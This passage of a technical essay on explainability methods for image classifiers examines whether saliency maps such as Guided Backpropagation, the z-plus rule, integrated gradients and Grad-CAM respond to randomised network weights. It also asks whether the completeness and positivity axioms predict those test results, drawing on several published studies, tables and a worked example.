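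The two results are less contradictory than they look, because blurring the sharpest edges of the main object will usually hurt a classifier, whichever method selects those edges. A map that ignores the later layers can therefore do well on photographs with one obvious object. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion tests are imperfect, since they feed the network implausible images. They also accept that a change to the model should change the explanation, but would use the randomisation test only to show whether randomisation has an effect.

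### When there is only one thing to highlight

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame failures on the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A good map of the trained network should highlight that digit, but a random network may respond to it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is faithful to both networks.

They express this as confounding. The task determines which images the experimenter uses and also what the trained network learns, so a test on one task cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the task. Their correction is to average over several tasks *t*:

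$$\sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image *x* for a network trained on task *t*, and *M′* is the random network.

They designed tasks on which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not:

- Half of the MNIST images lose their bottom half, and the network has to recognise the damaged ones.
- Each MNIST image gets an extra rectangle, an empty circle or nothing. One network learns to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy.
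- Two small photographs appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them determines the label. A ResNet-18 learned this task to about 77 per cent accuracy.

Like the gradient, Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. They also highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, whereas before the extra training they had covered both photographs.

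This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. It is weaker evidence about the later layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that could differ in every layer, including the early ones, on which the method is known to depend. Randomising only the top layers of the espresso network would be a better test. Yona and Greenfeld also show example pictures without similarity scores. And knowing that the method would respond on a specially designed task is little help to someone debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

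Yona and Greenfeld agree that any method used for debugging should depend on the model, but they suspect that this requirement, properly tested, is too weak to separate the methods people actually use.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, try to correct for noise. Their first variant of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), Smooth MPRT, averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also randomises the model's layers from the input upwards.

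Smoothing raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods and barely affected the z-plus rule or Guided Backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So noise seems to matter, but smoothing closes only about a tenth of the gap. Smoothing also turns the gradient method into a different one, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

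The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where *e* is the original map and *ê* the map of the random network. The idea is that a random network's output is more disordered, so its map should be too. Fresh noise is equally disordered both times and scores about zero, which removes its advantage.

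However, a histogram doesn't record positions, so if randomisation moved a highlight from the dog to the cat without altering its values, the score would be zero. A map that kept its outline but spread its values more evenly would get a positive score. The test therefore measures a different property from the one in dispute. No method was consistently best on it, and Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad.

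Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. They checked whether a test's scores and rankings stayed the same when the images or weights were disturbed slightly, and changed when they were disturbed severely. A perfect test would score 1. They used four combinations of dataset and network, with four groups of methods each. Averaging the 16 results for each test gives 0.65 for Efficient MPRT and 0.62 for Smooth MPRT, a small improvement on the original's 0.61. At least one of the new tests beat the original in every case, but each lost to it in four.

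The order of randomisation made a bigger difference. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped to chance after the first step in either direction. But the maps from the z-plus rule and Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when randomisation ran from the top down, and changed clearly when it ran from the bottom up. Hedström and colleagues prefer the bottom-up order because it disrupts the network more thoroughly, and they conclude that every method they tested is at least somewhat sensitive to the weights.

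Randomising from the input upwards cannot show that a method ignores the later layers, because it replaces the early layers first. The rank-1 theorem already predicts that z-plus maps depend on the layers nearest the input.

### What a user can still not do

The best defence of the original tests is that they can show when a method is unsuitable for a task. Adebayo and colleagues point out that every method fails to respond to some changes, and that a user should reject a method if the task requires it to respond to one of them, as debugging does. This argument applies whenever a user must tell two networks apart and their maps don't differ in any useful way. It doesn't depend on a ranking of methods or an ideal amount of change.

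Binder and colleagues object that it is unclear what the test measures in practice, because nobody deploys a network with random layers. But the problem the test detects also arises in an ordinary trained network when a user chooses another class. When the z-plus maps for a spaniel and a Persian cat are almost identical, they do not show the user which parts of the photograph favour one label over the other.

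| Verdict | After the objections |
|---|---|
| The z-plus rule and Guided Backpropagation nearly ignore the later layers of standard image classifiers | Stands. Noise and smoothness don't explain it, and tests that change only the class agree |
| Guided Backpropagation ignores the network altogether | Fails. The early layers matter, and so does the task |
| Integrated gradients and gradient times input fail on images | Stands for the visible outline, fails for the signs |
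| The gradient responds to the weights | Stands, although noise may exaggerate the response |
| Grad-CAM responds to the later layers | Stands. Its maps are smooth, so noise is an unlikely cause |
| A method whose similarity falls faster gives better explanations | Fails. Random numbers would do best |

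## How much two axioms can explain

Integrated gradients is complete and the plain gradient is not, and they respond differently when an experimenter randomises the weights. This does not show that completeness makes the difference, because the two methods differ in other ways as well. Completeness or positivity could explain the test results in four senses:

- Sufficiency: every method with the property gets the same result.
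- Necessity: only methods with the property get that result.
- Control: adding or removing the property changes the result while everything else about the method stays the same.
- Prediction: the property tells us how a method will do before anyone has tested it.

A property can be a cause without being sufficient or necessary. Some smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do, but people who stop smoking lower their risk. So control and prediction are worth checking even if a property is neither sufficient nor necessary.

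### Complete and positive maps can get any result

Montavon and colleagues follow their definition of consistency with two simple maps that satisfy it. For an image with $d$ pixels, one map spreads the output evenly, and the other puts it all on the first pixel:

$$R_p(x) = \frac{f(x)}{d} \ \text{ for every } p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_1(x) = f(x) \ \text{ and } \ R_p(x) = 0 \ \text{ for } p > 1.$$

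In the running example, ReLU(2*a* − *b*) at (3, 2), these maps are (2, 2) and (4, 0). If randomisation cut the output from 4 to 0.4, they would become (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0). Dividing each map by its largest score gives (1, 1) and (1, 0) before and after randomisation. Only the total depends on the network, so after normalisation neither map depends on the weights. Satisfying both completeness and positivity is therefore not enough to pass a randomisation test.

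The usual scores can hide this. A correlation is undefined when one of the maps is constant, and *Playing the network backward* sets it to zero by convention. The even map would then get a correlation of 0, the best possible score, and the one-pixel map would get 1, the worst. Adding a faint fixed pattern to the even map would raise its correlation from 0 to 1.

Completeness and positivity are not sufficient for failing a randomisation test either. One counterexample is the absolute value of the gradient, with every score multiplied by a common factor so that the scores sum to the output. In the running example, (2, −1) becomes (2, 1) and then (2.67, 1.33). This map is complete and positive whenever the output is positive and the gradient is not zero everywhere. It ranks the pixels in the same order as the absolute gradient, and that order changes strongly under randomisation on VGG-16.

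A similar conversion works for almost any method. Suppose the output is 6 and a method gives three pixels the scores 5, 1 and −3. Subtracting the lowest score from each gives 8, 4 and 0, and halving these gives 4, 2 and 0, which sum to 6. The pixels keep their order, and the heat map is the same when scaled from 0 to 1. So if a network's output is always positive, as a class probability is, every method that does not give constant maps has a complete and positive counterpart with the same signed rank correlation after randomisation. The converted scores satisfy both definitions even though they are poor attributions, since a pixel with no effect on the output can get a large share of it. Completeness and positivity therefore do not limit how well or badly a method can do on signed rank correlation.

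### Every combination is mixed

The plain gradient passes randomisation tests although it is neither complete nor positive, so neither property is necessary for passing. Guided Backpropagation also lacks both properties, and in the running example it returns the same map as the gradient, (2, −1). But its maps for image classifiers barely depend on the later layers.

The table compares these methods with others. It also has columns for positive propagation and a rival axiom, implementation invariance, which Sarpong and Commey define as requiring that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions.

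| Method | Complete | No negative scores | Positive propagation | Implementation invariance | Later layers randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | No | Yes | Changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | No | Yes | No | Barely changes |
| Gradient times input, images | Without biases | No | No | Yes | Signs change, picture persists |
| Integrated gradients, images | Yes | No | No | Yes | Signs change, picture persists |
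| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | No | No | Changes |
| LRP alpha-2 beta-1 | By design | No | Partly | No | Barely changes |
| Grad-CAM | Usually not | Yes | No | No | Changes |
| GradCAM_Pos | No | Yes | At one layer | No | Barely changes |
| z-plus rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Barely changes |
| Absolute gradient, rescaled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Changes |
| Even or one-pixel map | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Never changes |

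(The last three rows assume that the output is positive, and the z-plus row also assumes that no bias is.)

All four combinations of completeness and positivity are mixed:

- Neither property: the gradient changes and Guided Backpropagation barely does.
- Completeness only: DeepLIFT changes and LRP alpha-2 beta-1 barely does. Sixt and colleagues ran both through the same test, so the choice of test cannot account for the difference.
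- Positivity only: Grad-CAM changes and GradCAM_Pos barely does.
- Both properties: the rescaled absolute gradient changes and the z-plus rule barely does.

The pair in the first combination is enough to refute the strict hypothesis for completeness, for positivity, and for the two together.

Positive propagation explains the failures better, because both methods with a plain "Yes" in that column barely change under randomisation. But a method can fail without it. LRP alpha-2 beta-1 lets some negative relevance through and is still insensitive to the later layers, and the even map fails although it has no backward pass.

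### Changing one property at a time

Rescaling a map, as with the absolute gradient above, can usually make it complete without changing anything else the tests measure. Completeness alone therefore has almost no effect on the result. When an experiment seems to show an effect, something else must have changed too, as when Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed the input factor from integrated gradients.

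The effect of positivity on a randomisation test depends on how a method makes its scores positive. Subtracting the lowest score preserves the pixel ranking, so it doesn't change signed rank correlation. Taking absolute values can change the test result. For example, it makes integrated gradients on images fail on rank correlation, where it would otherwise pass.

Taking absolute values removed the part of the integrated gradients map that responded to the weights. Positivity explains that failure, but it cannot explain the others. Guided Backpropagation, for example, barely depends on the later layers even when its scores keep their signs.

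Changing the backward pass has a larger effect. In the pairs of methods that Khakzar and colleagues tested, dropping negative quantities made the maps for different classes almost identical. This happened with LRP, which stayed complete, and with Guided Backpropagation, whose finished maps can still contain negative scores. Positive propagation therefore determines the result, and neither axiom is needed for it.

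### The 2026 figures

*Playing the network backward* applies the same randomisation test to many of these methods. It randomises every convolutional and linear layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but keeps the trained normalisation layers. It then compares the maps from before and after, averaging their similarity over 565 photographs. Both similarity measures are near zero for unrelated maps. The rank correlation uses absolute scores.

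| Method | Designed to be complete | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, rank | ResNet-50, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | No | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Grad-CAM | No | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Grad-CAM++ | No | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 |
| LIME | No | 0.257 | 0.864 | Constant map | Constant map |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.075 | 0.868 | Constant map | Constant map |
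| LRP-γ | Yes | 0.092 | 0.370 | 0.254 | 0.130 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | 0.216 | 0.340 | 0.224 | 0.351 |
| LRP alpha-2 beta-1 | Yes | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.217 | 0.344 |
| LRP, ε-rule | Yes | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |

On VGG-16, the complete methods in the table produce less responsive maps on average, but the two groups overlap. The average rank correlation is about 0.2 for the complete methods and about 0.1 for the others. LIME is incomplete but retains more of its ranking than integrated gradients, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, retains less than Grad-CAM++.

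Rescaling also shows that incompleteness does not explain the gradient's low figure. The gradient map in this experiment takes the largest absolute value over the three colour channels, so it has no negative scores. Rescaling it to sum to the output would make it both complete and positive, but the rank correlation on VGG-16 would still be 0.013.

Positivity cannot explain any of the differences in the rank columns, because every map is made non-negative before the comparison. The correlations on VGG-16 still range from about zero to 0.341.

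The input factor fits the VGG-16 figures better. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the ε-rule all multiply by the input or its difference from a baseline, and all three retain far more than the gradient does. Integrated gradients also retains more on a vision transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.272 compared with −0.003 for the gradient. The pattern is weaker on ResNet-50, where SmoothGrad, which has no input factor, has a slightly higher rank correlation (0.233) than DeepLIFT but a lower HOG value.

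LIME and KernelSHAP maps still look like the image for a different reason. Both methods score superpixels, which they compute from the photograph by grouping neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The superpixel borders follow the edges in the image whatever the model's weights are, which explains the HOG values of about 0.86. Only one of the two methods is complete, so completeness would not have helped anyone predict this.

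These figures provide less evidence about positive propagation. The table has no row for Guided Backpropagation or the z-plus rule, and the experimenters also randomised the early layers, on which both methods depend. The rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues provides better evidence on prediction. It correctly predicted that DeepLIFT would become insensitive to the later layers if it did not mix signs, and it also fits the insensitivity of SplitLRP, which appeared six years later. SplitLRP's maps satisfy neither axiom, so the axioms would have given no reason to expect its insensitivity.

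*Playing the network backward* also compares the backward calculations themselves. It treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the pixels and uses the Hellinger distance to measure how much the routes differ between two networks. This distance is 0 if the walks are identical and 1 if they share no routes. For the walks that correspond to the gradient and to LRP, the distance jumped as soon as the experimenters randomised the first layer, even where the maps kept much of their structure. Across images, the change in the routes was almost unrelated to the change in the map, with rank correlations between −0.19 and 0.19.

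So a calculation can depend heavily on the weights and lose much of that dependence when its routes are added up into one score per pixel. Completeness and positivity describe only the final scores, which helps explain why they are poor guides to what the calculation has lost. (A user who has only the map is no better off for knowing that the routes changed.)

### Does the map depend only on the function?

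Implementation invariance looks like a more promising axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it alongside completeness, reasoning that an attribution should explain what a network computes, not how it was built. The gradient and integrated gradients satisfy it because their formulas use only the function and its derivatives.

The z-plus rule violates implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same attribution map. For non-negative pixel values *a* and *b*, one network can compute 2*a* − *b* directly, while another computes *a* + *b* and *b* in a hidden layer and then takes 2(*a* + *b*) − 3*b*. With a ReLU at the end, both output 4 at (3, 2). The z-plus rule gives the map (4, 0) for the first network. In the second, it assigns all the relevance to the hidden neuron for *a* + *b* and then splits it 3 to 2 between the pixels, which gives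 (2.4, 1.6). Guided Backpropagation also violates the axiom, since it can give *a* a score of 1 in one network and −1 in another when both output *a* over the same range of pixel values.

We might expect this pattern because a method that drops negative terms inside the network depends on where those terms occur. It can therefore give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function with their terms arranged differently. Implementation invariance would be a good rule for predicting which methods pass randomisation tests if every method that broke it also nearly ignored the later layers.

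DeepLIFT is a counterexample because it violates implementation invariance but still responds to the later layers. For non-negative pixels *a* and *b*, ReLU(2*a* − *b* − 1) is the same function as ReLU(ReLU(2*a* − 1) − *b*), and both output 3 at (3, 2). With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (4.5, −1.5) for the first network. In the second, the inner ReLU's input changes by 6 and its output by 5, so *a* gets 5 and *b* gets −2. Both maps are complete, but they differ, which violates implementation invariance. On VGG-16, DeepLIFT's 2026 figures are almost the same as those of integrated gradients, which satisfies implementation invariance.

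Grad-CAM is another counterexample. Suppose we insert a convolutional layer that shifts every feature map one place to the right, with enough padding to lose nothing, and rearrange the weights above it so that the network still computes the same function. The Grad-CAM highlight also shifts to the right, so implementation invariance is not necessary for a pass. It is also not sufficient, because the even and one-pixel maps depend only on the output value and therefore satisfy it.

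### Complete maps and questions about the network

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, completeness does not guarantee that a map is useful.

They consider methods that are linear and complete relative to a baseline, which may be a single input or a distribution of inputs. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

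For a function without interactions between features, completeness and linearity determine the whole map. A model with one feature has only one score, so completeness forces it to equal the change in output from the baseline. With a single baseline $x'$, feature *j* scores $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$, and in a linear model with a zero baseline this is $w_j x_j$. This product keeps the image visible when the weights are random. Here the axioms explain a test result, because every complete and linear method must have the same fault on a linear model. However, the explanation needs both properties and applies only to functions without interactions. On real networks, Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties but still got different results on the wine data.

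Suppose a function of one feature outputs 0 at the baseline, *x* = 0, and 4 at the input, *x* = 3. Any complete method gives the feature a score of 4, whether the function is still rising at *x* = 3 or peaked at 5 earlier and is now falling. A user therefore cannot tell from the score whether raising the feature would raise the output. Conversely, two functions can be identical near *x* = 3 and get different scores because their baseline outputs differ.

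Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A user sees one feature's score and must decide which of two kinds of behaviour the model has near the input, say rising or falling. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer on the hardest model of the first kind, and sensitivity the chance on the hardest model of the second. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

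Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which already reaches this limit. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and that the models considered include enough piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do.

The gradient does better when a user wants to know whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. A rule based on the gradient is always right about this, while methods that are complete and linear still do no better than guessing. The gradient succeeds because it describes the function at the input and does not depend on a baseline.

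A worst-case theorem could be irrelevant to ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took the functions $ax^n - x$, drew *a* from a normal distribution, and set *x* to 1. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear score had the opposite sign to the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To get the true answers, they varied each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and ran the network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

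The image result includes the gradient, which passes randomisation tests, but responding to the weights did not make its maps useful for these questions. The theorem also implies that a complete map can change under randomisation just because the output at the baseline has changed, even if the network behaves as before near the image. For a well-defined question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing directly by changing the feature and running the model repeatedly.

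The impossibility concerns what a user can infer from the map produced by a method with the two properties the theorem requires. Integrated gradients has both, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### A root point for every map

Sixt and Landgraf argue that, in deep Taylor decomposition, a suitable choice of root points can justify any map. Many people have nevertheless taken the method's theory as a reason to trust its maps. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 paper by Holzinger and colleagues that calls LRP trustworthy and robust because of its theoretical underpinning.

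The running example shows how. At (3, 2) the output is 4, and a root point is any input on the line where 2*a* − *b* is zero. Suppose we want *a* to score *s* and *b* to score the rest, 4 − *s*. The root point

$$(\tilde a, \tilde b) = \left(3 - \tfrac{s}{2},\ 6 - s\right)$$

lies on that line and gives exactly those scores. With *s* = 2 the root is (2, 4), and the decomposition returns the even map, (2, 2). With *s* = 4 it returns (4, 0), which puts everything on one pixel. With *s* = 0 the root is (3, 6), and *b* gets all the credit for an output that it reduces. Completeness holds for every *s*. Positivity restricts *s* to between 0 and 4, but this still allows either feature to get any share of the output.

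Other conditions narrow the choice. For instance, if pixel values must lie between 0 and 4, the root (3, 6) is not allowed, and *s* cannot be less than 2. But such restrictions come from the input domain, not from the two axioms.

Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, for which four axioms determine a unique formula. No comparable set of axioms singles out deep Taylor decomposition. Once we have fixed how to represent absent features, a set of axioms that determines a method's formula also determines how the method responds to any change in the network, so it can help explain the method's behaviour as well as justify it. Completeness and positivity allow more than one formula, so they don't determine the response.

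### Are axioms only meant to exclude bad methods?

Defenders of axioms can reply that nobody claimed axioms would predict test results. Montavon and colleagues say it is impossible in practice to list every property a meaningful map should have. They propose choosing an algorithm for other reasons and then checking that it complies with their definitions. On this view, an axiom can rule out a method without determining which one to use.

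Sarpong and Commey add that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct often amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. If so, a randomisation test cannot settle the disagreement, and failing to predict the test's result is not a flaw in completeness.

Judging attribution methods by axioms makes sense when a user needs exactly what an axiom guarantees, such as an itemised insurance premium whose items sum to the total. The user can then reject any method that violates the axiom, without running an experiment.

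The defence is much weaker if the aim is to exclude maps that do not depend on the network. Requiring both properties would exclude the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, all of which respond to the weights. It would allow the even and one-pixel maps, and the z-plus rule in the networks that rule was designed for. It would also allow an edge detector, which Adebayo and colleagues compared to maps that fail their tests. An edge detector produces no negative values, so when the network's output is positive, the detector's values can be scaled to sum to it. The resulting map is complete and positive, but only its total depends on the weights.

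A further axiom could close this gap. For example, it could require the normalised map to change whenever a change to the later layers alters which pixels affect the output, which would exclude the scaled edge detector. But this would also build the test into the definition of a good method, so the axiom could not explain why some methods pass and others fail.
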